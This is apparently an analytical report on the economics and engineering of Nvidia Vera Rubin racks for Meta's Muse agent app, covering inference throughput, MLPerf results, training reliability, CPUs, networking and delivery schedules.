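A chip that is only 2.4 times as fast can serve 29 times as many users if the required speed is close to the older chip's limit. Suppose that each decode step takes a fixed time, plus a little more for every request in the batch, and that Rubin does both parts 2.4 times as fast. Let *x* be the required speed as a fraction of the older system's top speed for a single user. At the required speed, the gain in throughput is then:

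gain = (2.4 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *x*)

| Required speed, as a share of the older system's top speed | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6× |
| 50% | 3.8× |
| 80% | 8× |
| 90% | 15× |
| 95% | 29× |

Near its limit, the older system can process very few requests in each step, while the newer one can still process a large batch. Beyond that limit, the older system can't provide the service at all, so a ratio between the two is meaningless. The calculation leaves out memory capacity and the delays between GPUs, so real results will be less regular.

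The DeepSeek R1 results roughly follow this pattern. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with their own July tests of GB300 and found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. The ratio grew to about four times at 200, narrowed, and then rose to 5.4 times at 300, the highest speed GB300 reached. Only Rubin reached 350, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens.

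The older system, GB300, reaches its limit at a lower speed with a larger model because its GPUs have to read more weights for each token. This may partly explain why the ratio for Kimi K3 is so high at only 50 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open is less than a third of Kimi K3's size, so GB300 should be further from its limit at that speed and Rubin's advantage should be smaller, though it may be greater for the larger Muse Wonder.

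Measured speed also depends on whether the wait before a reply is counted. Suppose a user waits two seconds for a reply to start, and the agent then writes 300 tokens in three seconds. What NVIDIA calls standard interactivity counts only the writing time and gives 100 tokens per second. End-to-end interactivity includes the wait and gives 60. A system with slow prefill can therefore score well on standard interactivity but poorly on end-to-end interactivity.

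### Reading the whole MLCommons curve

MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* site plots each system's throughput against speed per user, so buyers can compare systems at the speed they need. It also shows how throughput, speed and the wait for the first token change as the number of requests grows. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two widely separated points for Vera Rubin.

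| Requests at once | Tokens per second, whole system | Tokens per second per request | Wait for first token, slowest tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds or more |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds or more |

At the second point, the system produces 61 times as many tokens, but each request runs at a fifth of the speed. That is too slow for live use of the Muse app but acceptable for overnight jobs.

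The speeds in this table are total output divided by the number of requests. Calculated the same way, Nvidia's Kimi K3 run on Rubin comes to 40 tokens per second, not the 50.4 Nvidia reports. Nvidia's figure is an average that may give short, quick responses as much weight as long, slow ones.

Nexithon recommends setting a maximum wait and a minimum writing speed, then counting only the requests that meet both. It calls this count goodput, a term that means something else in training. As an operator adds requests, total throughput can keep rising after goodput starts to fall. Goodput would be a more useful measure for Muse than a maximum token rate, but Meta has not published its target response times.

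### How software and the choice of baseline change the ratio

CoreWeave's tenfold gain for Rubin is relative to GB200 results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues consider this comparison fair in one sense, because both systems were at the same early stage, but they think GB200 and GB300 results from July 2026 are a better guide for someone buying now. At slow speeds, GB200 costs a little over twice as much per token as Rubin based on the 2025 results, and about 1.5 times as much based on the July 2026 results.

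Software can speed up an existing machine as much as a new chip does. NVIDIA reports that GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 rose by up to 2.7 times in six months. If Rubin were five times as fast as GB300 at the start of that period, and its own software did not improve, it would be less than twice as fast at the end. Rubin's software is still new, so it probably has more room to improve than GB300's.

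The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius measured a larger effect on an eight-GPU server with Blackwell Ultra chips. According to Nexithon, they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours with 512 active coding sessions. When they added shared storage for the KV cache, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the shared storage, 60% of the prefill work was reprocessing earlier context.

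Older hardware can beat newer hardware on speed for a single user. In an August test described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a program called TileRT ran a GLM model on eight B200 GPUs at 340 tokens per second for one user. The previous best was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. But TileRT could handle only one request at a time, and the GB300 system produced more tokens per GPU in total.

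The October cost comparison shows how uneven the gains from a new chip can be. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B300 was 68% cheaper to use than the older B200 for Qwen3.5 but 40% more expensive for Kimi K3. The B300 used a 4-bit format for Qwen3.5 while the B200 used an 8-bit one, and only the B200 ran Kimi K3 with Nvidia's Dynamo software. AMD's MI355X was the cheapest of the four chips with a Kimi K3 result, costing 39% less to use than the B200. Meta also uses AMD GPUs, so its cheapest option for a given Muse model may not be an Nvidia system.

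Racks do not always beat smaller servers. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers outperformed GB200 and GB300 racks with that model. But Nvidia measured GB300 racks at up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of older H200 servers with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 80 times with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's weights do not fit in the memory of one eight-GPU H200 server, so the model has to be split across several servers connected by slower links.

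Meta has both GB200 and GB300 systems at Prometheus, so its gain from Rubin would depend on which one Rubin is compared with. vLLM reports 7.8 times as many tokens per GPU as on GB200. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GPU-hour costs 1.9 times as much on Rubin as on GB200, so each token would cost about a quarter as much on Rubin.

### "Up to" figures

Nvidia's 30-times figure is a maximum at one speed, and its 35-times figure may come from a different point on the curve. Neither is an average over all the speeds an operator might use. For a different model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Nvidia also advertises up to 10 times the tokens per megawatt of GB200 and a tenth of the cost per token, and it marks that performance as subject to change.

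Nvidia has also published results that imply much smaller gains, but these have received less attention. Running DeepSeek R1, Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens per second on 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 on 288 GB300 GPUs. Each Rubin GPU therefore produces about 16,400 tokens per second, 1.75 times the 9,400 from each GB300 GPU. The gain per watt would be even smaller, since each Rubin GPU uses more electricity.

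Changing the settings on a single machine can change its output by a large factor. In one of SemiAnalysis's examples, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, a thirtyfold difference on the same chip. A comparison of chips running at different speeds per user therefore can't separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of the settings.

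### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November, the research group Epoch AI proposed an index for comparing chips without letting each seller choose the test. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how much agent work each chip could do, measured in GB300 equivalents, so a chip with a score of 2 would do as much of that work as two GB300 GPUs.

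According to Nexithon, GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the H100 on the index, although GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The H100 is two generations older than Rubin. Each GPU in a GB300 rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an eight-GPU server. These estimates suggest that a new system can gain much more on agent work than in arithmetic speed, so Rubin's large ratios are not implausible in themselves.

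The index models what the hardware should be able to do, so it can't show whether engineers have written software that achieves this performance. In the MiniMax M3 results, the servers beat the racks, which differs from the order in the general estimate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to estimate how much the world's capacity for agent work grew. Computing capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times over the same period.

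### What a mixed workload would gain

The Muse app has both fast and slow work, so no single ratio applies to its whole bill. Suppose that Meta spends half its present serving cost on background jobs, which become 1.5 times as cheap on Rubin, and half on live conversations, which become 19 times as cheap. The new cost would be:

0.5 ÷ 1.5 + 0.5 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.36

The cost of the whole service would then fall by a factor of 2.8. If the cost of live conversations fell only by a factor of 3, the total would fall by a factor of 2. Even if live conversations cost nothing, the total could not fall by more than a factor of 3, because the background jobs would still cost a third of the original total. With a mix like this, Meta could reach its target of a tenfold cut only by also making the background work much cheaper.

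## Training Muse models on the new racks

The October agreement covers training as well as inference, so Vera Rubin racks could shorten the time Meta takes to train each Muse model. How much time they save depends on how fast the racks are and how often they fail, because a fault in one machine can stop a training run that uses thousands.

### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Meta reports reliability figures for two stages of Muse Wonder's training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The text already exists, so the GPUs can process many tokens in parallel, as they do in prefill. Calculating how to adjust the model's weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction, so each token needs about three times as many operations as in inference, or about 252 billion for Muse Spark Open.

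In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. For example, if two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. The simplest version subtracts that average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 when the system adjusts the weights.

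During reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts at a task one token at a time, just as it answers users, so this step is inference. In benchmark tests, NVIDIA (2026) ran it with two ordinary serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. Many methods that speed up serving also speed up this step. With prefix caching, for instance, eight attempts at one task can share the stored results of processing its instructions.

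Writing an attempt takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it but can take much longer, because memory limits the writing speed. If the GPUs reach 5% of their rated arithmetic speed while writing and 40% while learning, writing takes up 73% of the time. Doubling the writing speed alone would make the whole process about 1.6 times as fast.

The speed of each attempt matters most when tasks are long, and Meta trained Muse Wonder on "diverse, long-running tasks". An attempt that produces 200,000 tokens takes 67 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 17 minutes at 200. If the system waits for every attempt before it updates the model, GPUs that finish early sit idle. Engineers can avoid this by updating the model with the attempts that have finished, but the late attempts then come from a slightly outdated version.

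### How one machine stops a run

In a large pre-training run, many copies of the model work on different parts of the same batch of text. At the end of each step, the GPUs average the corrections from all the copies, and every copy applies the result before the next step begins. If one GPU stops or runs slowly, the others have to wait because the average is incomplete.

The more GPUs a run uses, the more likely one will fail. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a Meta study covering 150 million GPU hours, found that large jobs were the most vulnerable to failures. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), a presentation by Meta engineers, reports that hardware faults caused more than 70% of the interruptions when Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs.

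Goodput measures how much useful training remains after these losses. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives the example of a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from errors and so has a goodput of 90%. For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may do better because the GPUs that write attempts depend less on one another, so a failure may lose only the attempts on one machine. Google reached 93% with Gemini 2.5, which it trained across several data centers, but the two companies may count lost time differently.

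Meta's Muse Wonder runs had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU hours. A single GPU would take more than five years to run that many hours, while 8,000 GPUs take about six hours and 100,000 take 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the figure to more than 54,000 GPU hours, partly by fixing firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.

The time lost to an interruption depends on how quickly the run can restart. The system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data needed to resume training. After a failure, it returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. In their planning model, Quirk and colleagues assume a checkpoint every 250 seconds, so a failure loses about two minutes of work on average. They allow another minute to detect the fault and six to restart, for a total of about nine minutes per failure.

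| GPUs in the run | Time between interruptions at 47,000 GPU hours | At 54,000 GPU hours | Time lost at 47,000 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5 hours 53 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes | 3% |
| 16,000 | 2 hours 56 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes | 5% |
| 50,000 | 56 minutes | 65 minutes | 16% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 32% |

With 100,000 GPUs, improving to 54,000 GPU hours per interruption would cut the lost time from 32% to 28%, which is like adding about 4,000 GPUs. If each interruption takes nine minutes, goodput of 85% corresponds to one interruption an hour, or a run on about 47,000 GPUs. This is a very rough guide to the size of the Muse Wonder run, since Meta's recovery times may have been different and slow machines also reduce goodput.

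### Spare GPUs and faster recovery

Meta keeps spare machines ready so that a run does not wait for repairs. Quirk and colleagues modeled a cluster of 1,024 systems with 72 GPUs each, or about 74,000 GPUs. Each system has 36 trays of two GPUs, and each tray fails on average once every 20,000 hours, a little over two years. With nearly 37,000 trays, the cluster would have a tray failure about every 33 minutes. Repairs take 24 hours on average, so about 44 trays would be out of service at any time.

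If a 72-GPU system has no spare trays, one failed tray can put the whole system out of use, and Meta needs a complete spare system to replace it. Alternatively, the training run can use 64 GPUs and keep four trays in reserve. When a tray fails, a spare in the same system takes over and can use the same fast NVLink connections. The engineers compared both arrangements for groups of 72, 36 and 18 GPUs connected by NVLink.

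| GPUs in each NVLink group | Spares within the group | All spares, as a share of the cluster | Useful output, in GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 59,821 |
| 72 | 8 | 12.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.7% | 56,110 |
| 36 | 4 | 12.1% | 57,330 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 49,912 |
| 18 | 2 | 12.0% | 50,307 |

Groups of 72 with eight spares perform best, even though they leave more GPUs idle than any other arrangement. The idle GPUs use little power, so the system can give more to the working ones, which run 3.4% faster. Without this boost, groups of 72 with no internal spares would perform slightly better. Small groups need fewer spares, but they run the model more slowly because more of its traffic must leave the NVLink network.

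The last column accounts for both failures and these differences in speed. In the best arrangement, the GPUs spend only 68.5% of their total time on useful training. This figure counts idle spares as lost time, so it is not directly comparable with Muse Wonder's 85%. The model also assumes more frequent hardware failures, about one every 38,000 GPU hours. Meta uses the model to guide the design of its training clusters.

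A run can also drop the copy of the model that was using the failed GPU and continue with the others. This avoids a long stop but may leave hundreds of working GPUs unused. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a run in which each copy takes up eight racks. A system that drops whole copies needs 90 spare racks to keep the batch at full size without pausing. If the damaged copy can continue on its remaining GPUs at reduced speed, 16 spare racks are enough. With extra power for those GPUs, the copy can keep up with the others, so the run needs no spare racks and slows by less than 1%.

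Dropping a copy also means losing its share of the batch. *SPARe* (2026) proposes giving each share to more than one group of GPUs, so another group can process it if the first fails. This duplication takes some extra computation, and the run still has to return to a checkpoint if every group with the same share fails. The method is designed for runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, where the table above suggests that restarting after every failure would waste about a third of the time. The evidence for it comes from mathematical analysis and simulations.

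Spares keep a run going, but engineers still have to find the fault or it may happen again. This can be difficult because one failed link may cause thousands of healthy GPUs to report that they are waiting for data. For faults in NVLink or GPU memory, Meta may need help from Nvidia, which designs the GPUs and writes much of their firmware. A chip can also give a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Spares don't help with such a fault until someone notices it, and by then the errors may have spread to every copy of the model.

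### Reliability in the first months

Vera Rubin racks will probably fail more often at first than the Blackwell systems Meta has spent months improving. The new memory, faster links and higher power could each cause faults that did not occur on Blackwell. Some of Meta's experience should still carry over, because the new racks also connect 72 GPUs and can use the same approach to spares.

A fix for a new fault can take weeks to reach every machine. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026), an engineer describes a firmware update that the automation stopped after six days because too many machines in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours with a known hardware fault, so the update was not to blame. The team changed the check to ignore machines that were unhealthy beforehand and finished the update nine days later.

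Updating the low-level software on servers is harder when they are used for training, because training software depends closely on the hardware. Meta (2024) described upgrading servers gradually, so machines in the same cluster may briefly run different low-level software, but the software that a training job uses directly stays the same on all of them. New racks are likely to need more of these updates in their first months.

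A higher failure rate would not necessarily cancel out the gain in speed. If a Rubin GPU trained twice as fast as a GB300 GPU but failed twice as often, Meta could get the same speed from half as many GPUs, with the same number of interruptions. If Meta instead replaced 50,000 GB300 GPUs with as many Rubin GPUs, interruptions would come every 28 minutes rather than every 56, and losing nine minutes to each would reduce the speedup from 2 times to about 1.6.

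### The November training results

The first official training results for Vera Rubin came out on 16 November 2026 in MLPerf Training v6.1. This benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. NVIDIA compared Rubin with GB300 on seven tests.

| Model | Type of training | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
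|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | Pre-training, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2× |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | Reinforcement learning with GRPO, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.4× |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion weights | Pre-training, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 72 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Pre-training | 72 | 1.6× |
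| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

The DeepSeek-V3 test is the closest to pre-training a model like Muse Spark Open, which is also a large mixture of experts. Rubin finished in 4.14 minutes and GB300 in 8.03, making Rubin 1.94 times as fast. This test is the only one of these comparisons that used more than 128 GPUs, so the larger gain may come partly from its scale.

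Rubin kept almost all of its speed per GPU as the system grew. Koparkar reports that going from 256 GPUs to 1,024 cut the DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of 97%. The largest runs in this round used 10,240 GPUs on GB300 and GB200 systems, not Rubin. Rubin may lose more efficiency at that size because data has to travel between many more racks.

The DeepSeek-V3 run on Rubin was too short to show much about reliability. It used about 71 GPU hours in total, while Muse Wonder's training averaged 47,000 GPU hours between interruptions. Hardware that failed a hundred times as often as Muse Wonder's would probably still have finished the test without a fault.

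Rubin's lead would be larger over Meta's older GB200 racks. In the previous round, in June, GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. If that gain and the twofold gain from GB300 to Rubin applied to the same model, Rubin would be about three times as fast as GB200. Better software may increase Rubin's speed further. NVIDIA has since repeated three of the smaller tests on Rubin with newer software and got shorter times, although MLCommons has not verified them.

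### Why training gains less than serving

Rubin's largest serving gains came at speeds per user that GB300 could barely reach. Pre-training has no user waiting for each token, so engineers can fill the GPUs with large batches on both systems. The serving work most like pre-training is slow and high-volume, and there Rubin had only about a twofold lead per megawatt.

Large batches also mean that training speed depends mainly on how fast the GPUs do arithmetic. Rubin's rated advantage in arithmetic is only about 2.3 times, so training twice as fast would be a good result. Some of the work speeds up less, such as exchanging data between racks. Engineers try to do these exchanges while the GPUs are calculating, but faster GPUs finish sooner and leave less time for them. If 20% of a training step did not speed up at all and the rest ran 2.3 times as fast, the whole step would be 1.8 times as fast.

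The 1.4-times gain in reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because that stage includes so much inference. One likely reason is that the model can generate many attempts in large batches, where Rubin's advantage is smallest. The test also used only 64 GPUs, less than one rack. Long agent tasks might gain more, because a few slow attempts can delay an update and Rubin can generate each one faster.

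These gains may not make training much cheaper. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GPU-hour costs about 1.5 times as much on Rubin as on GB300. At that ratio, the DeepSeek-V3 run would cost about 22% less on Rubin, and the Qwen3.5 run would cost about 8% more.

The effect on electricity is even less certain, because figures for a Rubin GPU's power range from 1.4 to 2.5 times that of a GB300 GPU. At 1.94 times the speed, Rubin could do between 20% less and 40% more training per watt. Meta may value the time saved more than any cost savings, since a shorter training run lets it release a new model sooner.

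### Training one model on several generations of chips

Lee and colleagues write that all the GPUs at Prometheus will eventually work "in lockstep", which suggests that Meta wants to be able to use Vera Rubin and its older Blackwell systems in a single training run. This does not show that Meta has trained a Muse model on a mixture of chips, because a site can work as one machine and still run separate jobs on each generation. NVIDIA mentions only GB300 racks in its account of how Meta trained Muse Spark Open.

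A training run that mixes GB300 and Rubin GPUs is fastest when each GPU gets text in proportion to its speed. Suppose Meta combined 10,000 GB300 GPUs with 10,000 Rubin GPUs that were twice as fast. If every GPU got the same amount of text, the Rubin GPUs would finish early and wait, and the run would be as fast as one on 20,000 GB300 GPUs. If the Rubin GPUs got twice as much text, all the GPUs would finish together, and the run would be as fast as one on 30,000 GB300 GPUs.

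Engineers would probably keep each copy of the model on GPUs of a single generation, so that fast and slow GPUs would not have to exchange data at every layer. GB300 and Rubin GPUs have equal memory, so engineers could divide the model the same way on both, but a copy on GB200 might need more GPUs. When the system averaged the corrections from all the copies, it would have to give more weight to those that had processed more text.

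Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between chip generations than pre-training, because one group of GPUs can generate attempts at tasks while another updates the model. Meta could use Rubin for whichever part was slower and Blackwell for the other. The two groups would exchange only finished attempts and new weights, which requires far less communication than splitting each step of pre-training. However, different chips can round numbers differently, so engineers would have to check that both groups assigned nearly the same probability to each token. Otherwise, the system would update the model using choices it was less likely to make than the recorded probabilities indicated.

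## The processors, networks and sites Meta is adding

GPUs run the Muse models, but an agent also needs ordinary computers for its programs and files, and a network to connect them to the model. The October agreement covers these too, with Vera CPUs, Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField-4 chips.

### The computer behind each Muse user

Between model calls, much of the agent's work takes place on the user's virtual machine. *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) reports that each machine has two cores and 8 GB of memory and runs on an AMD server chip. *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that each also has about 100 GB of storage. These figures come from examining machines in use, not from a Meta specification, so other users' machines may have more or less.

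The two cores in each Muse machine are virtual CPUs, each of which usually corresponds to one thread, or stream of instructions, on the physical chip. Each physical core in these chips can run two threads at once, so the AMD chip's 128 cores can run 256 threads, enough for 128 Muse machines if none share threads.

A Vera CPU has 88 cores, 176 threads and up to 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Nvidia (2026). It could host 88 Muse machines on the same basis, and they would fill less than half of its 1.5 TB of memory. Because the AMD chip can host more, the case for Vera depends on how fast each thread runs and how much electricity the chip uses. Nvidia advertised twice the energy efficiency of x86 CPUs, the type that AMD and Intel make, when it announced a system for scientific computing. The gain for Muse could be quite different, because a climate simulation needs high memory bandwidth,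 while a browser often waits for one busy thread.

### When the CPU holds an agent up

A faster GPU can't shorten the time an agent spends running its tools. Suppose a user asks Muse to turn a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet. In one step, the model takes 1.5 seconds to write a short program, the virtual machine takes 3 seconds to run it, and a website takes 1 second to return an exchange rate.

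| Hardware | Model | Program | Website | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.5 s | 3 s | 1 s | 5.5 s |
| GPU twice as fast | 0.75 s | 3 s | 1 s | 4.75 s |
| CPU twice as fast | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| Both twice as fast | 0.75 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 3.25 s |

Here the faster CPU saves twice as much time as the faster GPU. Both may help little when the agent is comparing boots in online shops, because it spends most of its time waiting for other companies' websites.

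The Chinese brokerage report *传媒行业海外AI瓶颈之二* (于, 2026) describes three ways Muse increases demand for CPUs. Browsers and coding tools add computation, parallel tasks raise the peak load, and background work keeps machines busy for longer. Parallel tasks can cause delays on a machine with two virtual CPUs. If ten subagents each start a program that needs three seconds of one thread's time, the last will finish after about 15 seconds.

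Slow CPUs can also waste GPU capacity, because the session's KV cache may stay in GPU memory while the program runs. If the GPUs have room for 20 sessions like the one in the table, the model is writing for only about 5.5 of them on average. CPUs twice as fast would raise that to 7.5. Moving idle caches to CPU memory has a similar benefit, but a faster CPU may be simpler when the wait is only a second or two.

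### How many CPUs Muse might need

No published estimate gives the number of CPUs that Muse needs, but analysts at the bank Citi have estimated the number of GPUs. *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？*, 龙's Chinese-language account of their 6 October report, says Citi assumes that each day a typical user makes four simple requests and gives the agent 12 tasks, each with about eight model calls. Citi calculates that one GB200-class GPU can serve about 500 such users, so 100 million daily users would need 200,000 GPUs. The top of its range is 390,000.

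If each simple request takes one call, then a user makes 100 calls a day and each GPU has to handle one every 1.7 seconds on average. At Citi's rates, the app's roughly 2.5 million daily users would need only 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands at Prometheus. Yet Zuckerberg cited the app's computing needs as a reason for delaying its worldwide launch. Muse may use more computing than Citi assumes, or Meta may need most of its GPUs for training and other services.

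Citi gives only general ratios for CPUs. It estimates one CPU for every eight GPUs in training and one for every four in inference, with agents moving the ratio toward one CPU per GPU or more. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, so Meta would need another 36 CPUs per rack to reach one per GPU.

The table is a rough check based on the observed size of Muse's virtual machines. It assumes 100 million daily users, 88 virtual machines on each Vera CPU and Citi's lower figure of 200,000 GPUs.

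| Share of machines running at once | Machines running | Vera CPUs needed | CPUs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 million | 23,000 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 million | 114,000 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 20 million | 227,000 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 million | 568,000 | 2.8 |

Citi's ratio for agents would therefore be about right if a little under a fifth of users had a machine running at any moment. XenoSpectrum warns against multiplying two virtual CPUs by the number of users, because the machines do not run continuously and the browser may run on other servers. Meta could also let several machines share threads, since a machine waiting for a web page needs almost no CPU time.

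Nvidia's scientific-computing system fits 192 Vera CPUs in one liquid-cooled rack. At that density, the 227,000 CPUs in the third row would fill nearly 1,200 racks. Meta has not said which rack design it will use.

### Spectrum-X and the traffic between racks

NVLink connects the 72 GPUs of one system, and Ethernet, which is much slower per GPU, connects that system to everything else. In Catalina, Meta's GB200 system, each GPU has two 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, according to Lee and colleagues. Together the cards carry 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 900 over NVLink. A 12.3 GB KV cache, the size used earlier for a long session, would take about 14 milliseconds to cross NVLink and 123 milliseconds to cross the network.

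Congestion slows the network further. It occurs when data reaches a switch faster than the switch can send it on. The switch stores the excess in a small memory called a buffer. When the buffer fills up, the switch either discards data, which the sender must resend, or signals the sender to pause. A pause can also delay unrelated data waiting behind the paused data.

Conventional Ethernet often causes congestion even when the network has spare capacity. There are usually several paths between two racks, and the switch assigns each stream of data to one of them by a fixed rule that works much like a random choice. This is adequate for millions of small web requests, but AI training produces a few very large streams. If eight streams choose at random among eight equal paths, the chance that each gets its own is:

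8! ÷ 8⁸ ≈ 0.24%

In more than 99% of cases, at least two streams share a path while another path is empty.

During training, one shared network path can delay every GPU. Suppose each copy of Muse Spark Open is spread over 72 GPUs. At 16 bits per weight, each GPU has about 23 GB of corrections to average with the other copies. A common method sends roughly twice that amount, which takes 0.45 seconds at full speed. If two streams share a path, each runs at half speed and the exchange takes 0.9 seconds. If a training step takes five seconds, the extra 0.45 seconds would slow the run by 9%, unless the GPUs could keep calculating during the exchange.

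Serving Muse Spark Open needs less traffic between racks because the model fits easily in one rack. Its experts can exchange data over NVLink, so the Ethernet network only has to carry requests, tool results and KV caches. Congestion can still slow long tasks. If it delays one step in 100, about 40% of 50-step tasks will have at least one delay.

Nvidia designed Spectrum-X to spread each stream over whichever paths are least busy. Its network cards put the data in the right place even if it arrives out of order. Spreading the data doesn't help when many machines send to the same destination at once, as might happen when ten subagents return results to one server. The senders then have to slow down, so Spectrum-X also measures congestion and adjusts their speed.

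Meta said it adopted Spectrum-X for predictable, low-latency performance and better use of its equipment, but it has not published before-and-after measurements. Constellation Research's *Meta to double down on Nvidia's AI stack, including CPUs* reports that the February plan combines Nvidia's switches with the Facebook Open Switching platform, Meta's own system for running network switches. Meta therefore keeps some control of the network even where it buys Nvidia's switches.

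### What BlueField-4 takes off the main processors

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a chip with its own processor cores that sits between a server and the network. Suppose the Muse agent downloads a user's receipt. On a server without a DPU, the main CPU must check the incoming data against security rules, work out which virtual machine should receive it and send the file to remote storage, often encrypting it on the way. A DPU can do all of this and deliver the data directly to the virtual machine's memory.

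The saving depends on how much of the CPU's time these jobs take. If they took 20% of a Vera CPU's threads, the chip would have room for about 70 Muse machines, compared with 88 if a DPU did the work. But the DPU adds its own cost and power use, so it is worth adding only where there is a lot of this work.

Agents probably create more of this work than chatbots do, because an agent may run for hours and read or save files throughout, while a chatbot mostly exchanges short messages. 龙 reports Citi's view that agents increase "north-south" traffic, between computing servers and services such as storage and security, and so create more uses for BlueField-4 and Spectrum-X.

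BlueField-4 can help keep a GPU supplied with data, though it can't make the GPU calculate faster. Loading a long session's KV cache is faster than recalculating it only if the data arrives at 26 GB per second or more. Catalina's network cards can easily carry that much, so the bottleneck is more likely to be the storage or the processor managing it.

A DPU also helps with security because it runs separately from the server's operating system. If a malicious program escaped from a virtual machine and took over the server, it would not automatically control the network rules on the DPU. Nvidia's monitoring tool Sentry also uses BlueField-4.

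### Prometheus, Hyperion and the delivery schedule

Prometheus is the only site Meta has publicly linked to Vera Rubin racks, which Lee and colleagues described on 19 October as "arriving soon". On 17 November, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's product plans were on track. 中财网's *英伟达Q3破千亿创纪录 Vera Rubin驱动下季再冲1300亿* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 30 November, cites a brokerage note saying that the racks had reached several unnamed major customers. Meta may well have some of the racks by now, but neither it nor Nvidia has confirmed this.

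Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, which ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue, so most of that revenue still came from older equipment.

Citi's estimates for Muse imply a price of $35,000 to $49,000 per Blackwell GPU. If Rubin costs 1.5 times as much, as its hourly cost suggests, $20 billion would buy roughly 270,000 to 380,000 GPUs, shared among all of Nvidia's customers. Prometheus alone probably needs hundreds of thousands more GPUs to reach its planned total of about 1 million. Even if production grows quickly, Meta will have to compete with other buyers for them.

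Nvidia is trying to increase production. In November, Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of its circuit. The agreements support future supply but give no date for Meta's racks.

Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be much larger than Prometheus. Meta has raised the campus's planned capacity from 2 gigawatts to 5, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that Meta has raised the basic infrastructure budget from $10 billion to $50 billion.

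At the 3.15 kilowatts per GPU in Nvidia's Kimi K3 test, 5 gigawatts could supply about 1.6 million Rubin GPUs, before allowing for cooling. At the prices above, those GPUs would cost at least $83 billion, so the $50 billion is unlikely to cover all the computing equipment. Meta has not announced which chips will go to Hyperion. It will probably fill such a large site over several years, and the later buildings may get chips newer than Rubin.

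| Equipment | What is public | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Due soon at Prometheus as of 19 October | Number of racks, delivery dates, other sites |
| Standalone Vera CPUs | Large-scale deployment possible in 2027 | Number of CPUs, rack design, share for Muse |
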